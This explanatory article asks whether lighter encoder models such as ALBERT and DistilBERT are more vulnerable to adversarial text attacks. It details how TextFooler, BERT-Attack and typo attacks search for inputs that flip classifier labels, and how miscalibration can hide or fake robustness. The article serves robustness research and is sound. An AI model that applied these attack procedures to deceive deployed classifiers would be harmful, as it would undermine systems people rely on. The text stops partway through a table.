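# Are smaller language models easier to attack? Adversarial robustness and parameter count

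## What is an adversarial attack on a language model, and what makes a model lighter?

An adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate search for an input that makes the model err or drop its safeguards. An input found this way is called an adversarial example. The damage can be slight, as when one misspelt letter changes a model's classification of a film review from positive to negative. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse, can do serious damage.

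People often say that lighter language models are easier to attack. The usual examples are ALBERT and DistilBERT, two lighter variants of BERT, a model Google published in 2018. All three are tiny by 2026 standards, and they sort text into categories rather than chat. Judging the claim requires a definition of a successful attack and also of "light", because ALBERT and DistilBERT are light in different senses.

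### How an encoder classifier labels a sentence

BERT and its relatives are encoders, networks that turn a text into lists of numbers. Adding a small output layer makes an encoder a classifier. The other encoders follow the design that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out in *BERT*.

BERT's tokeniser first splits the sentence into units from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps common words whole, breaks rare ones into pieces, and puts a special marker in front of the first word. The model then looks up a vector for each unit, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard version, BERT-base. These vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions in the sentence, and a feed-forward step transforms each position on its own.

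After the last layer, the vector at the marker's position, C, serves as a summary of the whole sentence. The output layer is a matrix W with one row for each label. Multiplying C by W gives one raw score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

Nearly all of this comes from pretraining, during which BERT learned to guess hidden tokens in a large body of text (15% at a time) and to tell whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts every weight for the task. The output layer for a two-label task adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million.

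The probability is the useful part of the output for an attacker. Words can't be changed gradually, and most single changes leave the label the same, but each one shifts the label's probability slightly. The attacker can keep a change that shifts the probability in the right direction and build on it.

### A word-substitution attack, step by step

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, give a compact definition. Write F(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to a text x. The attacker wants an altered text x̃ such that

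F(x̃) ≠ F(x), with G(x, x̃) ≤ ε

where G measures how far apart the two texts are and ε is the largest distance allowed. Without the limit the problem would be trivial, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by writing a different review.

G is a stand-in for what a human reader would notice, and it is an awkward one for text. An attacker can add invisible noise to a photograph, but *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that two pieces of text are indistinguishable only if they are identical. (The page is part of the documentation for TextAttack, an open-source library of many published attacks.) Attacks on text therefore require only that the altered text look almost the same as the original or mean almost the same thing.

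*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, the best-known attack of the second sort, as a simple baseline. To illustrate how it works, suppose a classifier gives the sentence "The film is a charming comedy" a probability of 0.94 for "positive".

1. **Rank the words.** The attacker deletes each word in turn and queries the model again. Without "charming" the probability falls to 0.61, so that word's importance score is 0.94 − 0.61 = 0.33. "Comedy" scores 0.04 and "film" 0.02. (If a deletion flips the label by itself, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score.) Function words such as "the" and "is" drop off the list, because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
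2. **Collect replacements.** For the top word, TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours from a set of word vectors built so that synonyms lie close together. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and it discards any candidate that is a different part of speech.
3. **Check the sentence.** It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one, using a separate network that turns whole sentences into vectors. Candidates that fall below a similarity threshold go out. Say that "delightful", "enchanting" and "quaint" survive.
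4. **Query and choose.** The model gives 0.93, 0.90 and 0.58. None of the three flips the label, so the attacker keeps "quaint", the one that did most harm, and moves to the next word on the list. (Had several flipped it, TextFooler would have picked the one closest in meaning to the original.)
5. **Stop at the flip.** For "comedy" the candidates are "humour" and "farce". With "farce" the probability of "positive" drops to 0.41, the label becomes "negative", and the search ends. If the list had run out first, the attack would have failed on this sentence.

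The procedure is greedy, so it never reconsiders "quaint" and can miss a combination that would have worked. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that no successful attack exists.

The example has another weakness, which is also found in the literature. "A quaint farce" may not be as warm a verdict as "a charming comedy", so a human might well agree with the classifier. Jin and colleagues reported that human judges classified TextFooler's examples correctly, on samples of 100 sentences per task with two judges each. But when Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used 14 attack methods to build the benchmark described in *Adversarial GLUE*, only around 10% of the generated examples kept their original label according to at least four out of five annotators. The rest had changed meaning or confused people too. Both findings can be true, because four votes out of five is a strict test and the benchmark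 drew on many attacks besides TextFooler. Still, automatic similarity checks accept many examples that a person would reject.

### Synonyms, BERT's own suggestions, and typos

TextFooler's word vectors don't depend on context, so the neighbours of "sharp" are the same whether the sentence is about a knife or a critic. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces the vectors with BERT itself. The attack ranks words in much the same way, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then runs the unmasked sentence once through a pretrained BERT and takes the most probable words at every position. Leaving the words visible keeps BERT's suggestions closer to the originals. In the paper's example, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

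BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues therefore filter out antonyms with a dictionary.

Against a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews, BERT-Attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6%. BERT-Attack also changed fewer words (4.4% against 6.1%) and needed fewer queries per review (454 against 1,134). On SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler was more effective when altering the second sentence, cutting accuracy to 4.0% against BERT-Attack's 7.4%. Adversarial changes can also make text less fluent. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) gives an example in which "action and suspense" became "action and screenplay", and "tremendous skill" became "most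 skill". The classifier went from fully confident that the review was positive to 80% confident that it was negative.

Typo attacks change the spelling of words so that the text still looks right at a glance, instead of searching for replacements with a similar meaning. Vitorino and colleagues ran one that inserts a character, deletes one, swaps two neighbours, or substitutes a nearby key on the keyboard. In one of their examples, changing "without" to "wlthout" flipped the label of a 20-word review. Such changes work partly because the tokeniser has no entry for the misspelt word and breaks it into pieces. People easily overlook them, but a spellchecker can undo many of them. They can also take many queries to find. Against BERT, the typo attack averaged 381 queries, compared with 135 for BERT-Attack.

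A synonym attack tests whether a classifier depends on particular words when others would mean the same thing, while a typo attack tests how it handles misspellings of words it knows. There is no reason to expect the same model to be more robust to both.

### What the attacker can see

All the attacks described so far are black-box, meaning that the attacker has no access to the model's weights, architecture or training data, and can only send in text and read the result. Jin and colleagues assume that the result includes the confidence score as well as the label. Without the scores, their attack could not produce the ranking in step 1 or choose between candidates in step 4. Even with the scores, the search has little to guide it if the model's confidence barely changes, and Raina and colleagues show that this can make a model look robust when it is not.

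In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. They can find the influential words from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input number, instead of deleting words one by one. Wang and colleagues include a white-box attack that combines typos, synonyms and context-based replacements in a single optimisation. White-box access is the harsher test, and it is realistic for any model whose weights are public, including BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

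A transfer attack falls between these two. The attacker finds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Wang and colleagues relied on transfer to build their benchmark, keeping only examples that fooled several BERT and RoBERTa classifiers at once. (RoBERTa is Facebook's retrained version of BERT.) This matters when comparing models, because a fixed set of transferred examples reflects the weak points of whatever model it came from, while a fresh attack searches for each model's own.

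### Scoring an attack

Take N test inputs. The classifier labels C of them correctly before the attack, and the attack flips S of those C. Inputs that the classifier got wrong from the start need no attack, so the attacker skips them. Three measures follow:

- clean accuracy = C / N
- attack success rate = S / C
- after-attack accuracy = (C − S) / N

TextAttack's documentation gives an example run on 200 film reviews. The classifier, a small recurrent network, got 157 right, so its clean accuracy was 157/200 = 78.5%. The attack, which alters characters, flipped the model's classification of 128 of those 157 reviews, a success rate of 128/157 = 81.5%. The attack failed on the other 29, so the after-attack accuracy was 29/200 = 14.5%.

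The measures are tied together:

after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here, an original accuracy of 0.785 and an attack success rate of 0.815 give an after-attack accuracy of 0.785 × (1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.145. If an attack succeeds at the same rate on two models, the one that was less accurate before the attack will also be less accurate after it. Smaller models often start out slightly less accurate, so comparing after-attack accuracy can make them look easier to attack even when the success rate is the same.

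Query count, the number of times the attacker sends the model an input, measures the effort an attack takes. In the invented example it was 12: one for the original sentence, six for the deletions, three for the replacements of "charming" and two for those of "comedy". Studies report the average over many inputs, which was 32.7 in TextAttack's run. An attack may eventually succeed against two models but need twice as many queries for one of them, which matters if the operator of a deployed system watches for long runs of nearly identical requests.

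In Jin and colleagues' own tests on IMDB reviews, TextFooler cut a simple convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0%, using 524 queries per review. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, an attack success rate of 85%, and the attack took 1,134 queries per review. BERT, the heavier model, did better on every measure, but it had also been pretrained on billions of words, while only the convolutional network's word vectors came from such training. The comparison therefore cannot show whether size made the difference.

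Chat models need a different definition because a harmful request has no correct label to flip. Their attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as judged by a person or another model. An 80% success rate therefore means something different for a chat model than for a classifier.

### Four senses of "lighter"

A model can be light because it stores few parameters, does little computation per input, has few layers, or uses few bits for each weight. People rarely distinguish these properties because they often occur together, but a model can have one without the others. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) collects cases in which ranking models by parameters, by arithmetic operations or by speed gives different orders, and concludes that "no single cost indicator is sufficient".

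Quantisation makes a model lighter by storing each weight in fewer bits, without changing the parameter count. BERT-base's 110 million weights take up about 440 megabytes at 32 bits each, and 110 megabytes at 8 bits. Pruning, which removes weights or whole attention heads from a trained model, does lower the parameter count.

The other senses of "lighter" are easier to understand with a breakdown of BERT-base's parameters. Each of its twelve layers has about 7.1 million, with 4 × 768² in the attention step and 2 × 768 × 3,072 in the feed-forward step. Together the layers have about 85 million. Most of the remaining parameters, about 23 million, are in the table that holds a 768-number vector for every unit in the vocabulary.

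**DistilBERT** is lighter than BERT-base because it has fewer layers. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, cut the layers from 12 to 6 and kept the width. This did not halve the parameter count, because the vocabulary table stayed the same size. With 7.1 million parameters in each layer and 23 million in the table, DistilBERT has about 66 million, 40% fewer than BERT-base. It also needs less computation. On a CPU, one pass over a test set took 410 seconds, compared with 668 for BERT-base.

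DistilBERT is trained by distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, in this case BERT. The student trains on the same text as BERT, and for each hidden word it learns to match the probabilities that BERT assigns to the whole vocabulary, which carry more information than the right answer alone. The training objective also rewards the student for guessing the hidden word and for pointing its internal vectors in the same direction as BERT's. Sanh and colleagues copied every other layer of BERT into the student's six layers before training. When they started from random weights instead, the average score on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, fell by 3.7 points. The finished model kept 97% of BERT's GLUE score and trailed BERT by only 0.6 points on IMDB reviews.

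**ALBERT** (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) keeps all 12 layers of BERT's base version but stores only one layer's weights, so the text passes through the same layer 12 times. It also factorises the vocabulary table, splitting one large matrix into two smaller ones. The first gives each vocabulary unit a vector of 128 numbers, and the second expands that vector to 768. For a vocabulary of 30,000, this needs 30,000 × 128 + 128 × 768 ≈ 3.9 million parameters instead of 23 million. Together, the two changes reduce the model to about 12 million parameters.

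Lan and colleagues also measured the effect of each step. Factorising reduced the model from 108 to 89 million parameters, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 82.3 to 81.6. Sharing the layer caused most of both reductions, taking the model from 89 to 12 million parameters and the score from 81.6 to 80.1.

ALBERT's weight sharing does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. ALBERT-base still puts each unit of text through 12 layers of 7.1 million weights, as BERT-base does. *LEGAL-BERT* (2020) found that ALBERT-base labelled text at the same speed as BERT-base, while DistilBERT ran 1.7 times as fast despite having more than five times ALBERT-base's parameters. ALBERT-large has only 18 million parameters but ran at about a third of BERT-base's speed, because it makes 24 passes through a wider layer.

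The largest ALBERT model, ALBERT-xxlarge, needs more computation than BERT-large even though it has fewer parameters, about 235 million against 334 million (Lan and colleagues' count; Devlin and colleagues give 340 million for BERT-large). Its vectors are 4,096 numbers wide, compared with 1,024 in BERT-large. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width, so each pass through a layer takes 16 times as much arithmetic. ALBERT-xxlarge makes half as many passes, so it does roughly eight times as much arithmetic in total. In practice, Lan and colleagues found that it processed training data about three times more slowly. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) left ALBERT out of the comparisons in *XLNet* because the larger versions use so much more computation that they did not think a fair conclusion was possible.

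If ALBERT-base proves easier to attack than BERT-base, depth and computation cannot be the reason, because it has as much of both. The cause would have to be its smaller number of distinct weights, its repeated layer, or something else about how Google trained it. A difference between DistilBERT and BERT-base would be harder to explain, because DistilBERT has fewer layers and parameters, uses less computation, and was also trained to imitate a teacher.

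The "something else" is not a small matter, as the table shows.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Pretraining text | Tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 12 | Wikipedia and books, 16GB | WordPiece, 30,000 units |
| BERT-large | 340M | 24 | as BERT-base | as BERT-base |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 6 | as BERT-base, with BERT as teacher | as BERT-base |
| ALBERT-base | 12M | 12 passes through 1 stored layer | Wikipedia and books, 16GB | SentencePiece, 30,000 units |
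| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235M | 12 passes through 1 stored layer | as ALBERT-base; extra web and news text for the best results | SentencePiece, 30,000 units |
| RoBERTa-base | 124M | 12 | Wikipedia, books, news, web pages and stories, over 160GB | byte-level BPE, 50,000 units |
| XLNet-base | about 110M | 12 | Wikipedia, books, news and web pages, about 158GB | SentencePiece |

WordPiece, SentencePiece and byte-level BPE are different ways of building a vocabulary of word pieces and splitting text into them. Some of the parameter counts are less certain than they look. *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) lists 206 million parameters for ALBERT-xxlarge and 11.1 million for ALBERT-base, presumably because it leaves out parts that Lan and colleagues include. The XLNet figure is an estimate from the model's dimensions, which match BERT-base's.

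RoBERTa-base usually appears as the heavier, stronger model beside BERT-base, and it has some 15 million more parameters. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trace that increase to the larger vocabulary, since the layers have the same number and width as BERT's. The training changed far more, with ten times as much text, larger batches and no next-sentence task. XLNet-base also has BERT-base's depth and width, but its training objective is to predict words in shuffled order. Its entry in the table depends on the version. Yang and colleagues trained the base model in their paper on Wikipedia and books alone, but the downloadable version, which most people who run attacks will have used, was trained on the full data, according to the XLNet release notes.

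## What is the evidence that ALBERT and DistilBERT are easier to attack?

The idea that smaller language models are easier to attack came from image recognition. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (2021) justifies testing compressed versions of BERT by citing a 2018 finding by Su and colleagues that small convolutional networks are more vulnerable than bigger ones. *RoSearch* (2021) reported that small student models distilled from BERT were more vulnerable than BERT to direct attack. The paper gives several reasons, only one of which is about size: the students have fewer weights, their teacher wasn't robust, and nobody had designed them to resist attacks.

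*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) makes the general claim that deeper BERT models are better protected, based on a comparison of four sizes of BERT on a question-answering task. After the attack, the 2-layer model still gave exactly the right answer 11.8% of the time and the 24-layer model 14.3%, a small difference for models so far apart in size.

None of the evidence above is about ALBERT. In a 2024 study, Vitorino and colleagues attacked ALBERT, DistilBERT and three other models, and commented on their size.

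### Five models, three attacks

Vitorino and colleagues used TextAttack to attack five ready-made film review classifiers from a public library. The texts came from Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of 10,662 review sentences, half positive and half negative.

Two of the attacks are BERT-Attack and the typo attack described earlier. The third, the checklist attack, can only swap words for alternatives on a predefined list. This leaves few substitutions to try, and the attack made only about two queries per text.

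| Model | Parameters | BERT-Attack | Checklist | Typos | Average | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110M | 100% | 40% | 50% | 63% | 135.17 | 381.10 |
| RoBERTa | 124M | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 104.50 | 356.62 |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 100% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 104.86 | 355.20 |
| ALBERT | 12M | 90% | 10% | 80% | 60% | 98.67 | 339.15 |
| XLNet | about 110M | 100% | 10% | 90% | 67% | 85.33 | 362.89 |

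The percentages are the paper's misclassification rates, meaning the proportion of texts the model misclassified. The paper doesn't give parameter counts or averages over the three attacks. The parameter counts here assume the base version of each model.

Vitorino and colleagues write that the typo attack caused 50% of misclassifications in "the bigger and more complex LLMs like BERT and RoBERTa", 80% against "the smaller ALBERT" and up to 90% against XLNet. They don't argue that small models are easier to attack in general, though a reader could easily take the sentence as evidence for that claim. Their conclusions are about the differences between the attacks.

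### The rates do not follow size

The sentence about typos leaves out DistilBERT, which is much smaller than BERT and got the same 50%. It also ends with XLNet, which is no smaller than BERT-base and did worst. If size explained ALBERT's 80%, XLNet should have been near BERT.

The results from the other two attacks don't support the claim either. ALBERT did better than BERT against BERT-Attack (90% vs. 100%) and much better against the checklist attack (10% vs. 40%). DistilBERT did better than BERT against the checklist attack and equally well against BERT-Attack. Averaged over all three attacks, both light models did slightly better than BERT. RoBERTa, the heaviest of the five models, had the best average, but XLNet had the worst.

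(ALBERT's high typo rate may have more to do with its tokeniser, since XLNet also uses SentencePiece.)

The query counts support the claim better. BERT-Attack needed 22% fewer queries against DistilBERT than against BERT, and 27% fewer against ALBERT. The typo attack needed 7% and 11% fewer, respectively. But both attacks also needed fewer queries against RoBERTa and XLNet than against BERT, so BERT took unusually many queries to attack, and it is neither the largest nor the smallest of the five models.

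### How many reviews did they attack?

All fifteen rates in the table are multiples of ten, and the paper doesn't give the number of texts attacked. TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference* lists a default of ten examples, and ten texts per model would explain the round figures. The rates could also have been rounded, since the paper describes BERT-Attack's 100% as approximate.

If there were ten texts, BERT's 50% on typos would be 5 texts and ALBERT's 80% would be 8. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate lies, would run from 24% to 76% for BERT and from 49% to 94% for ALBERT. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this wide if the two models were equally vulnerable, which is about 0.35 here. For the wider gap between BERT and XLNet, 5 texts against 9, the probability is still 0.14.

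With 100 texts per model, the same percentages would be strong evidence of a difference. The intervals would shrink to 40–60% and 71–87%, and a gap this large would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand times.

The query averages are a further hint that the number of texts was ten. TextAttack skips texts that the model already misclassifies, so it may attack fewer than ten, and how many can vary by model. BERT-Attack's average of 135.17 queries against BERT is what 811 queries over six texts would give. The other averages are consistent with eight texts for RoBERTa, seven for DistilBERT, and nine each for ALBERT and XLNet. Out of ten texts, that would leave four skipped for BERT, two for RoBERTa, three for DistilBERT, and one each for ALBERT and XLNet, which matches the checklist attack's misclassification rates of 40%, 20%, 30%, 10% and 10%.

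This is probably not a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that the misclassification rate includes texts the models got wrong before any attack, and that the checklist attack changed none of their predictions. But this is an inference from rounded numbers, and some of the paper's other figures don't fit it. Half of the remaining query averages don't match these text counts, and the checklist attack's average of 1.06 changed words on BERT can't be an average over ten or fewer texts.

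If the inference is right, ALBERT's advantage on the checklist attack would disappear, because that column would only record mistakes on unmodified reviews. The typo attack would have flipped one of BERT's six texts, two of DistilBERT's seven, seven of ALBERT's nine and eight of XLNet's nine. The gap between BERT and ALBERT on typos would then be wider, with a p-value of about 0.04 on Fisher's exact test. That is suggestive, but it rests on fifteen attacked texts, and it is the most striking of six comparisons between BERT and a lighter model, one of which could easily look this strong by chance.

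### ALBERT in larger tests

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, ran the same typo attack on both models, using up to 1,000 texts per task. On AG News, where the model sorts news stories into four topics, the attack succeeded against 90.0% of BERT's correct answers and 88.0% of ALBERT's. On MNLI, a sentence-pair task like SNLI, the rates were 57.6% and 58.2%. The gap between the models, 30 points on film reviews, was two points or less on these tasks, and ALBERT was slightly harder to attack on AG News and slightly easier on MNLI. ALBERT could still have a particular problem with film reviews, which neither task tests.

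The same paper has results for many more attacks. On MNLI, ALBERT was easier to fool than BERT with seven of the nine attacks, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, and the other two succeeded every time against both models. On AG News, ALBERT was harder to fool with seven of the ten attacks, and some of the differences were much larger. TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with synonyms, succeeded against 72% of ALBERT's correct answers and 51% of BERT's. CWBA, which edits characters, succeeded against 58% of ALBERT's and 87% of BERT's. Testing with only one of these two attacks would therefore have given a misleading picture of which model is more robust.

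*VertAttack* (2024) attacks classifiers, which read text horizontally, by writing some words vertically. When the attack targeted each model directly, it left BERT with 6.7% accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes and ALBERT with 14.7%. ALBERT also kept more accuracy than BERT on the three other tasks where the attack targeted both models directly, though on one of them the difference was less than a percentage point.

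A comparison within the ALBERT family goes against the claim that smaller models are easier to attack. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tested classifiers that detect machine-written text against an attacker who paraphrases the text to evade them. Without any defence, ALBERT-base (12 million parameters) failed 63.6% of the time, while ALBERT-large (18 million) failed 97.1% of the time. The gap is large, but one pair of models on one task can't establish that bigger ALBERTs are weaker.

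### DistilBERT in larger tests

There is stronger evidence that DistilBERT is easier to attack. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied a defence in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, but they also attacked undefended versions of BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT. They drew 1,000 test examples for each task, and one task uses the same film reviews that Vitorino and colleagues used.

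| Task | Attack | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | TextFooler | 92.5% | 94.9% | – |
| | BAE | 62.1% | 67.3% | – |
| | SemAttack | 83.2% | 90.2% | – |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | TextFooler | 96.4% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| | BAE | 57.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% |
| | SemAttack | 86.4% | 91.7% | – |
| News topics (AG News) | TextFooler | 88.3% | 90.1% | 77.7% |
| | BAE | 74.8% | 77.8% | 65.5% |
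| | SemAttack | 52.7% | 52.1% | – |

The figures are attack success rates. BAE, like BERT-Attack, uses a pretrained language model to suggest replacement words. SemAttack is a white-box attack that searches the model's internal word vectors.

DistilBERT was easier to fool than BERT in seven of the nine comparisons, and in the other two the models were within a point of each other. The largest gap, seven points for SemAttack on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, is much larger than the choice of 1,000 texts would produce by chance. Many of the other gaps are only two or three points, and fine-tuning either model again might change its result by that much. ALBERT, by contrast, was harder to fool than BERT in three of the four comparisons, by about ten points on AG News.

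Yang and colleagues also attacked models on a different dataset from the one they were fine-tuned on. DistilBERT was again easier to fool on reviews. But when the models were fine-tuned on SNLI and attacked on MNLI, all three attacks did slightly better against BERT. BAE, for example, had a success rate of 82.6% against BERT and 77.7% against DistilBERT. So DistilBERT's disadvantage may depend on the task.

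*The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a similar small gap on SST-2, where TextFooler left BERT with 6.0% accuracy and DistilBERT with 3.7%, so both models were wrong on nearly every example under attack.

Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024) make the most explicit claim that DistilBERT is easier to attack, in *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*. They ran BERT-Attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews and concluded that compressed models are more vulnerable than the large models they replace. BERT-large, their 340-million-parameter baseline, lost 40% of its accuracy, while DistilBERT lost 63%, falling from 92.2% to 34.4%.

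Rai and colleagues count BERT-base as one of the compressed models, and it did worse than DistilBERT, the smaller model distilled from it. BERT-base lost 76% of its accuracy, falling from 91.3% to 22.0%. DistilBERT therefore looks fragile compared with BERT-large but robust compared with BERT-base. However, the attack may have been unfair to BERT-base, because Rai and colleagues also used BERT-base to propose the replacement words. A model's own suggestions may be especially good at fooling a classifier built from the same pretrained weights.

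## How can the measurement create or hide a difference between small and large models?

DistilBERT was easier to fool than BERT by two to seven points in most tests, while ALBERT was easier to fool than BERT under some attacks and harder under others. Differences of that size can come from how researchers train the models, run the attack or score it, even if the models are equally robust.

### Two metrics, two rankings

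Suppose an attack cuts a large classifier's accuracy on test texts from 95% to 20% and a small one's from 80% to 18%. The large model looks slightly more robust if we compare accuracy after the attack. But the attack flipped 79% of the large model's correct answers (75 of every 95) and 78% of the small one's (62 of every 80), so the small model looks slightly more robust by attack success rate.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can also rank real models in opposite orders. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) fine-tuned four encoders and attacked them on whole test sets. On SciTail, another task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler left BERT with 44.5% accuracy and BGE-M3, a newer model with 567 million parameters, with 45.0%. BGE-M3 also had higher clean accuracy (94.5% against 92.8%), so its attack success rate was higher too, at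 52.4% against 52.1%. The gaps are negligible, but a paper that reported only one metric could have called either model more robust, depending on the metric.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) use attack success rate because after-attack accuracy favours the model with the higher clean accuracy. They argue that a mistake counted in after-attack accuracy could reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness. In their tests on IMDB reviews, clean accuracy was as low as 86.1% for the smallest model and at least 95.5% for the largest.

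Attack success rate is biased in the opposite direction, against the stronger model. It counts only texts that the model classifies correctly before the attack. A weak model's mistakes are mostly on hard texts, which leaves mostly easy ones to attack. A strong model gets some of the hard texts right, perhaps only narrowly, and those are easy to flip. One remedy is to compute the success rate only on texts that both models classify correctly.

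### When extreme confidence looks like robustness

Raina and colleagues made a classifier look three times as robust without changing a single one of its answers. They took a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and changed only the temperature T in the softmax function, where l stands for the raw scores:

p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(l_i / T)

Dividing every score by the same number, called the temperature, doesn't change which score is highest, so the label stays the same. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores and pushes the highest probability towards 1. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, while accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

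An invented review, "The film is a charming comedy", shows why. The table gives the probability of "positive" at the normal temperature and at T = 0.01, as a computer would store it in the usual 32-bit format.

| Text sent to the model | Positive score minus negative score | T = 1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 2.75 | 0.94 | 1.0000000 |
| "charming" deleted | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.0000000 |
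| "comedy" deleted | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.0000000 |
| "charming" → "delightful" | 2.59 | 0.93 | 1.0000000 |
| "charming" → "quaint" | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.0000000 |
| "quaint" and "farce" together | −0.36 | 0.41 | 0.0000000 |

At T = 0.01, the search goes wrong at each stage:

1. Every deletion now lowers the probability by zero, so TextFooler ranks the words in an arbitrary order.
2. Among the replacements, "delightful" and "quaint" both return 1, and the attacker can't see that "quaint" has almost flipped the label.
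3. The attack needs two changes, and it can only find the second by building on the first. Unless some single swap flips the label by itself, the search has nothing to build on and fails.

The sentence with "quaint" and "farce" still fools the model. The attacker just has no trail leading to it.

Raina and colleagues checked the first stage directly by comparing TextFooler's ranking of the words on the normal model with its ranking on the overconfident one. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They attribute the low correlation to a noisy signal. With only two labels, changing the temperature can't reorder the words in exact arithmetic, so the noise probably comes from rounding.

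An attacker who can see the raw scores can undo the trick. They choose a temperature that makes the probabilities fit the true labels on some ordinary texts, run the attack on this recalibrated copy, and send the resulting examples to the original model. Temperature doesn't change the predicted label, so any example that fools the copy also fools the original. Accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.8%, so none of the gain was real robustness.

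Very low confidence can also raise a model's measured accuracy under attack. On AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.6% for the normal model, 59.2% for an extremely underconfident version and 84.8% for an extremely overconfident one.

This can also happen by accident. When Raina and colleagues rescaled every training update to the same length, DeBERTa's average confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.96%, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%. Recalibration lowered that accuracy to 18.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning, recalibration barely changed it (17.82% before, 17.80% after). The risk of a misleading comparison is therefore greatest when the small and large models were trained differently, as a distilled student and its teacher are.

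### A baseline no better than guessing

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) compared BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and Flan-T5, a 250-million-parameter model that writes its answers as text. It reports that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while attacks on the other two models never succeeded. The smallest model did worst, so a reader could easily take this as evidence about size.

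The first problem is that BERT's accuracy was only 48% before the attack. The task, SST-2, has two labels, so random guessing would score about the same. Wang and Lin's fine-tuned BERT scored 91.5% on it. Most likely, nobody had trained the output layer of the BERT that Gidatkar and colleagues attacked, in which case its answers had little to do with sentiment even before the attack.

BERT got 48 of the 100 sampled sentences right, and TextFooler flipped 45 of those 48, a success rate of 93.75%. (The paper also gives a formula that divides by all 100 sentences, which would make the rate 45%.) The 93.75% figure happens to be close to the 92.8% that follows from Wang and Lin's figures for a properly trained BERT, so BERT may well be as vulnerable as the paper claims.

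RoBERTa's 0% attack success rate comes from only seven texts. BERT-Attack ran on 20 texts, skipped the 13 that RoBERTa already misclassified, and failed on the other seven. (Another table in the paper puts RoBERTa's clean accuracy at 20%, which would leave only four texts.) With no successes in seven attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from 0% to 35%.

Chance alone doesn't explain the result, because the same attack flipped all seven of the texts that BERT got right. A broken classifier could explain it. If a model gives every input the same label, its accuracy will be poor, but no attack can change its answer, so the attack success rate will be exactly 0%. RoBERTa's results match this pattern, and so do Flan-T5's, with 35% clean accuracy and no successful attacks. When Wang and Lin attacked a properly fine-tuned RoBERTa on all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences, TextFooler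 cut its accuracy from 93.8% to 7.8%.

Gidatkar and colleagues did not test their three models in the same way. They ran TextFooler on BERT and Flan-T5, and BERT-Attack on BERT and RoBERTa, so neither attack was run on all three. By their description, RoBERTa was also doing a different task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The study therefore can't be used to rank these models, by size or by anything else.

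### How long the attacker keeps trying

Attack success rises with effort, so a single success rate only describes a model at one budget. If the budget is very small, every model looks safe, and if it is very large, every model looks hopeless. Wang and Lin's results on SST-2 show the second problem:

| Model | Parameters | TextFooler success | TextBugger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109M | 92.8% | 69.3% |
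| RoBERTa-base | 124M | 91.7% | 66.4% |
| DeBERTa-base | 184M | 91.0% | 58.4% |
| BGE-M3 | 567M | 92.9% | 59.3% |

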